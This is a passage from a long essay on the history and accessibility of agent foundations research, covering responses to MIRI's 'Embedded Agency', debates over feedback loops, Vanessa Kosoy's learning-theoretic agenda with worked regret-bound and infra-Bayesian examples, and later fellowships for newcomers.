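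Most questions in the comments were about meaning and relevance. One reader asked what "larger" and "smaller" than the environment meant, and why an embedded agent couldn't use ordinary Bayesian reasoning with hypotheses that were only roughly right. Someone replied with a link to the next instalment, on world-models, which had just appeared. Another reader asked what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represented, and what the other big pieces were. Garrabrant declined to give a percentage and said he was trying to find the other pieces.

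One critic thought the whole text overcomplicated a simple matter. Hutter had already proposed a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, and the critic thought this version could handle embedded agents. But it still needs more computation than any of those programs, which is the difficulty Soares had described for a Solomonoff reasoner with a time limit.

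Outside readers could also use the text to correct each other without help from MIRI. In one exchange, a reader proposed reversing the idea and speaking of an "embedded environment" inside the agent, since we observe our laptops much as we observe our thoughts. Another replied that this description fits Alexei just as well as Emmy, so it can't be what distinguishes them.

The sequence also reached people who were undecided about the subject's importance. A Cambridge series on safe AI chose Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" for one session's reading, and its announcement said some consider a theory of embedded agency key to important safety problems while others think it is "not so important".

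In August 2020 Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised all versions of "Embedded Agency". Demski explained in *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020) that the old text had often "gestured at an idea" without explaining it. The new introduction to the five-and-ten problem was slower and jumped between topics less. Random exploration and Newcomb-like problems, previously covered in a few sentences each, got full sections. The text versions also gained a discussion of whether humans make the same kind of mistake as the agent.

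The revision also withdrew the first version's claim that the statistician's correction for luck was "the end of the story" for that form of Goodhart's law. It added that the correction can be too hard to compute and depends on having the truth among one's hypotheses. These changes made the obstacles easier to understand but didn't add a success criterion for counterfactuals.

### The case for curiosity

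In *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the afterword to MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant explained why they had said so little about AI risk. Most people who work on these puzzles do so because of the risk, but the afterword leaves out the long arguments about which insights AI developers will need. Demski and Garrabrant were also tired of readers mistakenly looking for a direct link from each puzzle to a particular disaster, as if MIRI expected a future system to fail by being "too Bayesian" or expected engineers to write AI in second-order logic.

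*Embedded Agency* makes a more general argument. Today's concepts of agency stop working when applied to an agent inside its world. Developers who still rely on those concepts when they build very powerful systems will be in a bad position. Ordinary work on making AI more capable probably won't fix the concepts, because intelligence can arise without anyone understanding agency, as human brains did through evolution.

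Embedded Agency also argues that curiosity is useful in practice. A curious researcher is more likely to go back and check shaky premises than one who asks only what will help with safety, who may rely on them to reach a solid result sooner.

This advice is sensible for someone who already has good judgement about which puzzles are deep, but it is harder for a newcomer to use. If each puzzle were directly linked to a failure, an outsider could at least look for flaws in that link. Without one, the newcomer has to accept or reject the general argument, which supports work on all the puzzles equally and doesn't help in choosing between them.

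In a comment on the sequence, Garrabrant described his way of working using a story from the researcher Evan Hubinger. Garrabrant had given Hubinger a puzzle about getting a fixed number of simple robots through any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions, looked for counterexamples and repaired them. Garrabrant would instead prove everything he could about the robots until one result turned out to be the solution. He thought agent foundations worked forwards in this way, while most other alignment research started from a plan and worked backwards. With the maze puzzle, though, both of them could tell when they had solved it.

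### Thirty exercises

Shortly after the sequence, MIRI offered newcomers exercises they could finish. In *Fixed Point Exercises*, Garrabrant (2018) wrote that people sometimes asked him what mathematics to study for agent foundations. His first answer was that the introductory class in every subfield had helped him much more than later classes. His second was that one could learn enough to understand all fixed-point theorems.

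A fixed point of a function $f$ is a value $x$ with $f(x) = x$. Any continuous function from the interval $[0, 1]$ to itself has one, because its graph must meet the line $y = x$ somewhere. Fixed-point theorems appear throughout the field. The market in *Logical Induction* needs prices at which a trader who reacts to them no longer wants to trade, and the programs in the five-and-ten problem need a way to refer to their own code.

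The *Fixed Points* sequence (2018) has about thirty exercises, in three sets on topology, self-reference and repeated application of a function. Readers posted solutions in the comments, some as working Python programs. One reader didn't understand how a question in the second set could treat a pair of sentences as a single input, and got an explanation. So a beginner could find out whether an answer was right, although Garrabrant said the exercises weren't directly connected to AI safety.

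The sequence ends with examples of research that uses fixed points, including *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* and a post that presents reflective oracles as a solution to a related problem. Someone who had done the exercises could then go on to a precisely stated problem. In 2019 Demski added a research field guide, written with local groups such as MIRIx in mind.

### Deconfusion and private research

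Two weeks after the afterword, Soares (2018) gave MIRI's fullest account of deconfusion in *2018 Update*. He defined it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and why subtracting infinity from both sides seemed to leave 8 equal to 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think clearly about infinity, though he was not as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor, because he could learn the right concepts, which Cantor and others had worked out.

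On this account, a success is easy to recognise afterwards, since other people can pick up the concept and use it, but much harder to recognise in advance. Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that MIRI couldn't yet do this for alignment. For instance, a chess computer reasons about the board, not the whole world, which seems to be one reason nobody fears it will take over. But Soares couldn't say exactly what "reasoning about the whole world" means, or why a hunter-gatherer's confused ideas about a forest full of spirits count as a model of the world while a chessboard does not.

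Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding could do. MIRI's researchers had their own ideas about which small feats showed progress, but he guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the work academically interesting but of no practical use.

MIRI was also starting new research that might have made this easier. It planned to write software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test its researchers' intuitions and experiment on some alignment problems. Soares said the new work "gives out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations had, so new staff no longer needed to match MIRI's research taste so closely. Good engineers could now contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician.

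Outsiders couldn't see the results that might have guided them, because MIRI had decided "to default to nondisclosure on new results" (*November 2018 Newsletter*, 2018). Soares wrote that MIRI wouldn't distribute the technical details any time soon. He also mentioned having found a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda about agents that build successors like themselves. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but added that he wasn't spending much time on papers.

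A commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post that announced Soares's update, called the closed-by-default policy "quite sensible" because researchers need to focus. That may be right for the people doing the research, but the policy withheld the material most useful to everyone else: worked examples of a vague question becoming a testable one, and of attempts that failed. MIRI continued to publish on embedded agency, so newcomers still had problems to think about. But MIRI no longer showed much of its own progress, which newcomers needed to see to learn how to recognise progress.

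### A list of important problems

Five years later, in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott discussed how to strengthen the field. They took the field's value for granted and asked whether it should become more like an ordinary academic field.

MacDermott was hopeful because few people had tried to find better theories of agency, so there was little evidence that it couldn't be done. He suggested having junior people who knew the alignment literature work as assistants to experienced scientists in fields such as information theory. But he didn't know of a good introduction for those scientists that made a common-sense case that basic research on agency could reduce the risk from powerful AI, a case *Embedded Agency* had deliberately left out.

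Gietelink Oldenziel argued that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up specialised knowledge over many years and look opaque from outside. Such a group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, so it has nothing finished to show. He also thought there were many "false prophets", and guessed that at least 90% of academic science was irrelevant or otherwise bad. He proposed betting on many different groups, as a venture capitalist does. This is reasonable for a funder who can afford fifty bets, but a newcomer with one year can make only one, and has no obvious way to tell which opaque groups are making progress.

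Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, was disappointed that the three had talked about mentorship and grants while "no one is actually looking at the technical problems". He thought a field finds its paradigm when researchers with different viewpoints agree on some important problems and try many approaches, until one solves several of those problems. Hoping for newcomers with entirely new and illegible agendas seemed to him like unwarranted helplessness.

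Kwa proposed a different conversation, which would begin with the most important problems in as much detail as possible. A problem had to be tractable to count as important. The participants would then ask which techniques had shown promise, and which problems most needed people from machine learning, neuroscience or category theory. He gave three examples:

- a sound notion of a goal with limited scope, which humans have all the time
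- a mathematical model of agents that keeps the good properties of logical inductors and has others as well
- further study of agents with incomplete preferences

One of the three participants replied that he agreed and would be open to such a discussion.

Another commenter, aysja, responded to the dialogue with nearly the opposite advice. Ammann had warned about people who enjoy the puzzles of agency but can't connect them to AI risk, whereas aysja thought the field needed more of them. aysja argued that nobody yet knew which concepts were right, so a list of particular problems could make everyone think alike and miss surprising facts about agency. Narrow problems would be welcome once the field had more of a foundation. aysja noted that Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday had all explored openly before they or others had a theory, and thought it a mistake to hold all research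 to "the same standards of legible feedback loops".

### Shannon, Darwin and Faraday

Faraday, Darwin and Shannon did not work backwards from a narrow problem, but all of them had plenty of feedback. When Faraday moved a magnet through a coil of wire, the needle of his meter either moved or stayed still. Soares, who also used Faraday as an example, described hundreds of pages of detailed laboratory notes that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Maxwell could do this because the notes recorded what had happened. Darwin bred pigeons, dissected barnacles and soaked seeds in salt water to see whether they could survive a sea crossing. Shannon worked for a telephone company whose engineers already knew a lot about sending messages over noisy lines, and his theory had to fit what those lines could do.

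So the three examples support only part of aysja's argument. They show that a scientist can do great work without a precise problem or a known application, but not that a scientist can do it without regular contact with something that might prove them wrong. The phrase "legible feedback loops" covers both a clear goal and that regular contact. The difference matters to newcomers, since Faraday's apprentice could have repeated an experiment without sharing Faraday's intuitions about fields.

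Kwa's position also has a weakness. He admitted that nobody can yet give precise requirements for a goal with limited scope, and he didn't name the extra properties he wanted in a model of agents, so two of his three important problems would look much like the boxes of 2014. His third is more specific, and outsiders have done more with it. Thornley's shutdown proposal led to theorems and then to experiments on trained agents.

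The field's history gives some support to both sides. Nobody in 2014 could have written down the criterion that solved much of logical uncertainty, which suggests that demanding precise problems then would have been premature. But researchers found the criterion after posing a narrow test and then two exact questions. The shutdown problem shows the risk that aysja had in mind. Its precise statement attracted good work, but later versions left out the condition about successors, which had been the hardest to meet.

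A newcomer could reasonably take a middle course and treat each narrow problem as provisional. Working on it produces quick feedback, and a failure may show that the problem was stated wrongly. Armstrong's failed proposal for utility indifference was useful in this way. This approach requires someone to write the narrow problem down first, even if they expect to replace it.

Another commenter on the dialogue compared the field to climate science. Most climate scientists choose their questions because they want to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is trying to understand the climate. Agent foundations researchers could likewise study agents for their own sake and regularly check whether the results would help. The comparison explains well how research can be driven by curiosity and still be useful, but agent foundations has nothing like the instruments and century of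 records that climate scientists can use to check their work.

### Altair's essay and thought experiments

The same dispute returned in 2025 under Altair's essay *Agent foundations*. Altair argued that the field lacks understanding, not data. Chemists needed experiments because they couldn't learn from everyday life what matter is made of, but people spend their whole lives among agents, so he thinks they already have the information they need. He pointed out that cosmologists worked out the origin of the universe without being able to experiment on it.

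Cosmologists have telescopes, though, and observations have ruled out many of their theories. Mateusz Bagiński, who found the essay persuasive in other respects, suggested that the theory of agents might turn out to be more like the study of complex systems than like the theory of computation. In the study of complex systems, a surprising observation often comes before the theory. For instance, biologists had measured how an animal's energy use varies with its size before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the rule from the networks that carry supplies around the body.

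This time aysja defended theory with better examples, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Leo Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an irregular kind of crystal. The critic who wrote the most about the essay had complained that people forget the elegant mathematics that came to nothing. In reply, aysja said that most experiments come to nothing too, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were.

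The critic answered that a discarded experiment is a sign that the method is working, because a test against reality has ruled something out. The theories on aysja's list had survived because scientists later tested them.

The critic is right about how people came to trust those theories, but aysja is right that a thought experiment can be a real test before anyone does a laboratory experiment. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Physicists had very good evidence for that law, so any account of the demon had to explain what stops it from breaking the law. The five-and-ten problem is a similar test because everyone agrees that the agent should take the ten. People disagree about Newcomb's problem, so someone who would take both boxes won't count it as a success when a theory recommends taking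 one.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which deals with energies that physicists can't reach. He thought both fields studied extreme cases that experiments couldn't test, and he asked for predictions about current or near-future AI systems. Altair said the comparison misdescribed his goal, since he wants a theory that makes such predictions.

Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at continuing sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, which gives simpler programs more weight, and he reported that they apparently were. He also cited Peter Bloem's finding that training a model on a similar artificial task improved its predictions of ordinary text. Wyeth called the connection "very loose", and it concerns how systems learn, not how they choose or pursue goals. But the prediction could have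 failed, and anyone with access to a language model can check it.

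## The learning-theoretic agenda: a clear standard with a high cost of entry

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda comes close to what Kwa asked for, because it lists many problems and gives a mathematical test for many of the answers. Kosoy, whose 2015 draft on optimal predictors had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers, described the agenda in a 2018 essay and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and starts from AIXI and its faults. But she takes her standard of success from statistical learning theory, an established branch of computer science that studies what a learner can achieve and how much data it needs.

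### Regret bounds

Regret is how much less reward an agent collects than the best policy for its environment would have collected. Someone can usually name that policy only in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\,r^* - E[r_1 + \ldots + r_T]$$

where $r^*$ is the best policy's average reward per round and the $r_i$ are the agent's own rewards.

Suppose one slot machine pays \$1 with probability 60% and another with probability 50%. Anyone who knew this would play the first machine and expect \$600 from 1,000 plays. An agent that picks a machine at random each time expects \$550. The \$50 difference is its regret, which grows to \$500 after 10,000 plays, so the agent isn't learning.

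A regret bound is a theorem that limits an agent's regret in every environment of some class. If the regret never exceeds $2\sqrt{T}$, for example, the agent loses at most 2 cents per play over 10,000 plays and 0.2 cents per play over a million. The theorem shows that the agent learns and how fast. Logical induction has no such guarantee of speed, which is one of Kosoy's complaints about it. She also objects that it covers only beliefs, while she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals.

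This standard can settle whether a proposed definition of an agent succeeds. Someone either proves a bound for a class of environments or finds environments in the class that make a bound impossible. AIXI fails for the class of all computable environments, and the proof takes a few lines. An agent has two buttons and can press only once. In one world, button A gives a reward of 1 per round forever and button B gives 0 forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. If the agent presses A with probability $p$, its regret over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)T$ in the first world and $pT$ in the second. One of these is at least $T/2$, whatever $p$ is, so no agent can learn both worlds.

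Kosoy calls irreversible situations like this traps. She attributes the failure to the usual definition of a guarantee rather than to the agent, since no agent could do better. Most theorems avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake can be undone, which, as she says, is obviously false in a world with cliffs.

Ruling out traps isn't enough either. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types a 20-bit password, and a wrong guess sends the agent back to the start. The password adds only about 20 bits to the description of the environment, and an agent that knows it can reach the reward in 20 steps. One would like a bound that grows slowly with both numbers, but there are more than a million possible passwords, so an agent that doesn't know the right one needs about half a million guesses on average, and every extra bit doubles that.

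So part of the agenda is to repair the success criterion. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise that no method could have inferred, and requiring fast learning only of the environment's structure. She hasn't settled on a definition of "structure", but algorithmic statistics has some candidates. A newcomer who proposes a definition can at least test it on the password example before attempting a proof.

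### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Kosoy's best-known work is about agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world because it is too complex, a difficulty that Emmy faced in *Embedded Agency*. Learning theorists call this setting non-realizable. They have a well-developed theory of prediction in this setting, but know much less about agents whose actions affect what happens next.

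Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might see. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one regularity and leave everything else open. The agent judges each policy by its worst result over the set, and Appel and Kosoy call whatever picks that worst case "Murphy". In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said the idea came from imprecise probability, which mostly decision theorists and economists had used.

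Their example of a regularity is "every other bit is a 0". In a small game based on it, an agent watches 100 bits, and before each one it can bet on 0, bet on 1 or pass. A correct bet earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The hypothesis contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are 0, with no restriction on the odd ones.

| Policy | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Bet on 0 at even places, pass at odd places | 50 |
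| Bet on 0 everywhere | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Always pass | 0 |

No policy can guarantee more than 50, because the odd bits might be fair coin tosses, on which every bet is worth nothing on average.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether the even bits are all 0 or all 1. It can pass on the first two bits and then bet that every later even bit will match the second. This guarantees 49 points, one fewer than if it had known the rule. The general definition of regret for a policy $\pi$ and a hypothesis $H$ is

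$$\max_{\pi'} \min_{\mu \in H} E_{\mu,\pi'}[R_T] \;-\; \min_{\mu \in H} E_{\mu,\pi}[R_T]$$

where $R_T$ is the total reward and $\mu$ is Murphy's choice of environment. In the game, the regret is 1 however long the sequence is.

The bound holds whatever the odd bits are, even if a machine that can run the agent's program produces them. A Bayesian agent that bets on whichever bit it considers more likely could do much worse. If none of its hypotheses includes such a machine, the machine can output the opposite of each bet, making the agent lose everything it won on the even bits.

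An agent that always plans for Murphy sounds too pessimistic. Appel and Kosoy answer that a score of 50 is only a lower limit, and that the agent does better if nobody is playing against it. That is true of the score, but an agent that skips every odd-numbered bit also misses any pattern in those bits that its hypotheses leave out. Kosoy has conjectured that a few axioms might single out the worst-case rule, which she thinks would resolve much of the doubt about whether the rule is right.

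### Why a set of distributions is not enough

Appel and Kosoy started with plain sets of environments but had to abandon them because they could find no good way to update the sets. They wanted an agent's later choices to agree with the plan it would have made at the start. The problem appears in a game where the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called Copy, it gets 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and can't put a probability on either.

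Saying "tails" after tails helps in Copy and costs nothing in Reverse Heads. The expected rewards of the two remaining plans, before the toss, are:

| What the agent says after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". But once it sees heads, each answer gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to the plan. In Appel and Kosoy's solution, the agent remembers the reward it would have received in each environment if the coin had landed tails, which was worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding these amounts restores the figures in the table. Their hypotheses therefore contain this quantity as well as probabilities.

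They also wanted to represent Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to what the agent would do. In one environment, the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box and has put \$1 million in it. In another, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and has left the opaque one empty. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so he always picks the one where the prediction is correct. An agent that takes one box therefore gets \$1 million and an agent that takes both gets \$1,000, so the worst-case rule favours taking one box.

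The trick looked contrived. A later comment on the sequence says it began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now follows directly from the most elegant version of the mathematics. The treatment of such problems is one of two results that Kosoy can't see how to get from other approaches to non-realizable worlds.

### The list of problems

The 2023 agenda has eighteen numbered research directions, many of them with several smaller questions. Some extend known theorems. In another, Kosoy conjectures that in repeated games, players who usually choose the best response but sometimes choose a slightly worse one end up with outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. Take 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier for program games. Against a player who always defects, always defecting gets 100 points and tit for tat gets 99, because it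 loses only the first round. Against tit for tat, always defecting gets 102 points and tit for tat gets 200, so these players will drift away from always defecting. Kosoy leaves some of the conjecture's conditions open, such as whether to limit the size of the players' strategies.

Kosoy describes many of the problems as "shovel-ready", meaning that people can start on them in parallel. Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy thinks this is wrong for her agenda, and she later wrote that the bottleneck was still the number of competent researchers.

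Her corrections to the list are good evidence that outsiders can judge some of these questions. A conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its long-run goals was false as stated. She had defined a type of environment under a new name, but it was already in the literature. Academic researchers had made significant progress on another direction that she hadn't known about. When someone works close to an established field, more people can check their results, but they are also more likely to repeat existing work.

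### What a newcomer has to learn

The original posts on infra-Bayesianism are hard to read. Appel and Kosoy warned that the sequence had "the math textbook issue", with new concepts that build on each other and too much material for one sitting. They organised a group reading on Discord. LessWrong's topic page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, estimates reading times of 82 minutes for the three main posts of August 2020 and 153 minutes for the five posts of proofs, though the proofs take longer than that to read.

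Even Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who admires Kosoy's work, had difficulty understanding parts of her view. He wrote in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) that part of the problem was "just pedagogy". Kosoy acknowledged in 2023 that most of what she and her colleagues had written was technical, so people were confused about its purpose and she kept having to explain it in private conversations.

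Other people tried to explain the subject. The topic page lists at least eight attempts between 2021 and 2025, including a video series. It also lists a set of exercises and an advertisement for a job communicating the subject. In 2023 the researcher John Wentworth offered \$500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others added \$980. No entry did exactly what he asked. He paid 75% of the money to David Matolcsi for a non-technical account, which he thought was the best conceptual explanation so far, though it didn't connect the ideas to the mathematics.

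Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend their sequence as an introduction, because it "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy". They send readers to a newer series by Brittany Gelb, which begins with *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Kosoy has also published video lectures and a *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), which she uses with the people she mentors. The list ranges from papers on regret bounds to a book on algebraic geometry and statistical learning.

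The posts are now much easier to approach, but Kosoy still expects a lot from people who want to do research. For the 2026 summer fellowship at PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, she wanted people with a strong background in mathematics who had already proved non-trivial original theorems. She also hoped they would have a publication or preprint. The typical applicant would be a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science, although formal credentials weren't required.

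The projects were smaller than these requirements suggest. A fellow would choose an idea from Kosoy's list and write a more detailed or rigorous account of it, perhaps proving some basic results. Exceptional fellows might then get paid positions at CORAL, a research group working on the agenda, if there was funding.

Kosoy (2025) had already proposed a separate programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, but it didn't take place that year for lack of funding, and she directed people to PIBBSS. One prospective applicant asked to see the list of projects before spending time on an application. The request was reasonable, because a newcomer who can't yet judge the problems depends on the mentor to choose good ones.

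In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli alignment organisation, announced a prize for work on the agenda. Kosoy wrote her 2023 overview partly to help people compete for it, and at least one entrant published a submission.

### Who produced results, and who checked them

Several people who entered through Kosoy's mentoring have produced work. She taught in MATS starting with its winter 2022 cohort, and one scholar from that cohort later got a long-term position working on the agenda, according to her *Agent foundations track in MATS* (2023). Hanna Gabor, another MATS scholar, wrote about "infra-Bayesian haggling", an approach to groups of agents. The approach didn't exist when Kosoy wrote the overview, and she later called it the most promising direction on that topic. Ali Cataltepe found a way to account for running time in one of Kosoy's proposed languages for describing environments. Gergely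 Szűcs took part in a short MATS research sprint in early 2023 and published an interpretation of quantum mechanics in Kosoy's framework a year later.

This is better evidence that strangers can contribute than anything the 2014 agenda produced. But Kosoy chose the scholars, supplied most of the ideas and judged the results, so it doesn't show that they could have recognised a promising direction without her.

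The papers on regret bounds are easier for outsiders to judge. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which was also her master's thesis, extends the slot-machine problem to machines that only restrict the possible outcomes to a set. She gives an algorithm with an upper bound on its regret and, for some cases, proves lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm. Any learning theorist can understand the claim, but checking it is harder because the appendices run past page 140.

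*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends a nearly universal method for deriving regret bounds to the infra-Bayesian setting. Its funders included MIRI and the British government's research agency ARIA. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy thanks Shay Moran, a learning theorist, for suggesting two approaches. The two people she thanks for finding errors in drafts are Appel and Kosoy's husband, Marcus Ogren, who also works on the agenda. So an outside specialist could offer useful ideas, but people close to Kosoy seem to have done most of the detailed checking.

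*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites two of Gelb's posts as well as the original sequence, which suggests that the newer explanations are reaching researchers. Infra-Bayesian agents are designed for worst-case robustness, so the result in the title is little evidence of how they compare with classical agents in ordinary conditions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) concerns a question close to one on Kosoy's 2023 list, about how much computation a learner needs in her bandit setting.

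### From a proved bound to a safe system

A regret bound also has to be relevant to real AI systems, which takes a separate argument. Kosoy compares her aim to cryptography. She argues that if researchers can prove a design is aligned in a mathematical model, they only have to become confident in the model's assumptions, which is easier than trusting a long series of informal steps. But a secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password, and she accepts that people would have to check the assumptions just as carefully in a real AI system. She also argues that experiments alone can't show how a system will behave at a new scale or in a new situation.

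Kosoy also gives a more general argument for why a particular subproblem matters for alignment. If researchers don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it is probably unaligned, because nobody knows how that part works. Like the argument in *Embedded Agency*, this supports every subproblem equally, so it doesn't help a newcomer choose one. It also assumes that people can't make something reliable before they understand it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot explained their efficiency, although Kosoy says concepts such as heat and work make engines easier to reason about. Her best reply is that engineers could learn from a burst boiler, but people might not get a second attempt with a powerful AI.

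That reply makes traps especially important, because a bound that assumes every mistake is reversible leaves out the mistakes she worries about. She has proposed ways to deal with this, such as starting from actions known to be safe and using them to discover others, but the general problem is still open.

She also has a speculative proposal, called Physicalist Superimitation, for using the theory. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which computations are agents, identify one of them as its user, and infer the user's goals from the user's past. It would then choose the policy that best serves those goals on average over all the hypotheses. In 2023 this was still an informal sketch, and Kosoy thought the case for a general theory of agents was much stronger than the case for this proposal.

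The framework that one part of the plan depends on could not represent an agent that prefers that some computation not run, so an AI might ignore a user who objected to a simulation of someone suffering. Kosoy called this constraint "bizarre" and by far the framework's biggest problem, and has since proposed a solution. People could find the flaw without a regret bound because the theory was precise enough to have a consequence they could reject.

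Byrnes raised the main objection to relying on bounds. He distinguished starting from the algorithms people may build from starting from the properties they want, as Kosoy does. Byrnes argued that an advanced AI could fail in strange ways, and that researchers would have to rule these out directly before they had any chance of proving a regret bound. If he is right, most of the safety work comes before the theorem, and the bound only confirms that it succeeded. Attempting a proof may still help researchers find failures, as with the two buttons, but only failures that the mathematical model can represent.

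Another test of the theory's relevance is whether it applies to today's AI systems, which nobody designed to satisfy Kosoy's theorems. She thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, already learn in roughly the way her theory should describe. If so, a good theory of deep learning would help connect her theory to these systems. But she gives work on deep learning theory a lower priority, partly because many academics already do it and partly because breakthroughs could make AI more capable.

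Later reviewers of the overview disagreed about how much this work matters. One, who had recommended the overview to colleagues in mathematics, thought these might be the problems that automated alignment researchers should one day solve. Another liked the agenda's elegance but considered safety research based on AIXI overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research.

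## Problems sized for newcomers since 2023: a fellowship and cash bounties

MIRI, where agent foundations began, closed its agent foundations team in 2024. MIRI (2024) announced in June that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or financially sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided against both. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had started scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and had begun turning to public awareness and governance in 2023. Demski (2024) reported in August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, that he had been out of a job for over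 a month and had not yet found funding.

MIRI attributed the closure to lack of time, so it is little evidence about whether the problems were well chosen. But newcomers lost the institution that had written most of the field's introductions. By then other people were setting problems for newcomers. Altair, who defended theory without experiments in his 2025 essay, was recruiting fellows for his small research group, Dovetail. The following spring, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered cash for proofs.

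### "What are your feedback loops?"

Altair had set out his own problems in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023). Many are about optimization, which he describes as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. He wants to define optimization, measure how much of it happens inside a system, and tell whether a machine-learning system contains an optimizer.

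He checks his ideas against a list of examples, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution, and humans. A beginner can do the same with a proposed definition, such as that an optimizer is anything that reliably ends up in a few of its possible states. The ball qualifies, since it ends up at the bottom from almost any starting point. The beginner must then decide whether to accept that result or reject the definition, and the list doesn't show which is right.

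One reader thought agent foundations was probably important but asked how anyone "would know if we were making real progress", and whether researchers could get feedback more often than every few years. Another replied that insisting on quick feedback makes research short-sighted. This second reader argued that when a researcher sees something interesting that nobody else has noticed, other people can't easily confirm it, because if they could, they would probably have thought of it already. The example was Einstein, who noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten more years to turn it into a theory, relying heavily on his own taste in theories in the meantime.

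The first reader agreed that too much pressure could damage research, but was asking for some effort, not a strict rule. They also thought people could deliberately learn good taste. Einstein's taste may have kept him on course for ten years, but newcomers have no comparable reason to trust theirs, so being able to learn it matters a great deal to them.

Altair refused to estimate when he would solve any particular problem. He had started in early 2022 and, comparing himself to a doctoral student, expected to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year. But in early 2025 he wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research.

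### Ten weeks at Dovetail

Altair advertised his first fellowship in September 2024. Four fellows worked with him for about three months, and he then extended the programme by four more months. In the first period they wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two opinion pieces.

They published no papers, mainly because they had no results, according to Altair. He had seen projects of similar length produce papers, but most of these involved experiments. Within three months, a group can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse the outcome, and it often has something to publish even if the hypothesis was wrong. He thought agent foundations needed longer, though he also partly blamed his own inexperience.

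Explaining existing work gave the fellows some feedback, because people find out where their understanding stops when they try to explain a theorem. Reading papers together also went well. But the fellows spent most of the three months catching up on the background. Altair had let them choose their own projects, and he couldn't keep up with four separate technical projects. He concluded that some fellows would have been equally happy working on a shared problem, and that the fellows should have presented their projects to each other within the first few weeks.

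Dovetail (2025) advertised the next round, funded by a grant from the British research agency ARIA. The round lasted ten weeks, could be extended to a year, and was open to anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, inside or outside academia. Applicants had to be ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics but didn't need to know any agent foundations. Dovetail expected fellows to need about six weeks to understand how the concepts related to the problems, which left four weeks for research. It warned that results usually took longer than ten weeks, so it asked only for a write-up at the end.

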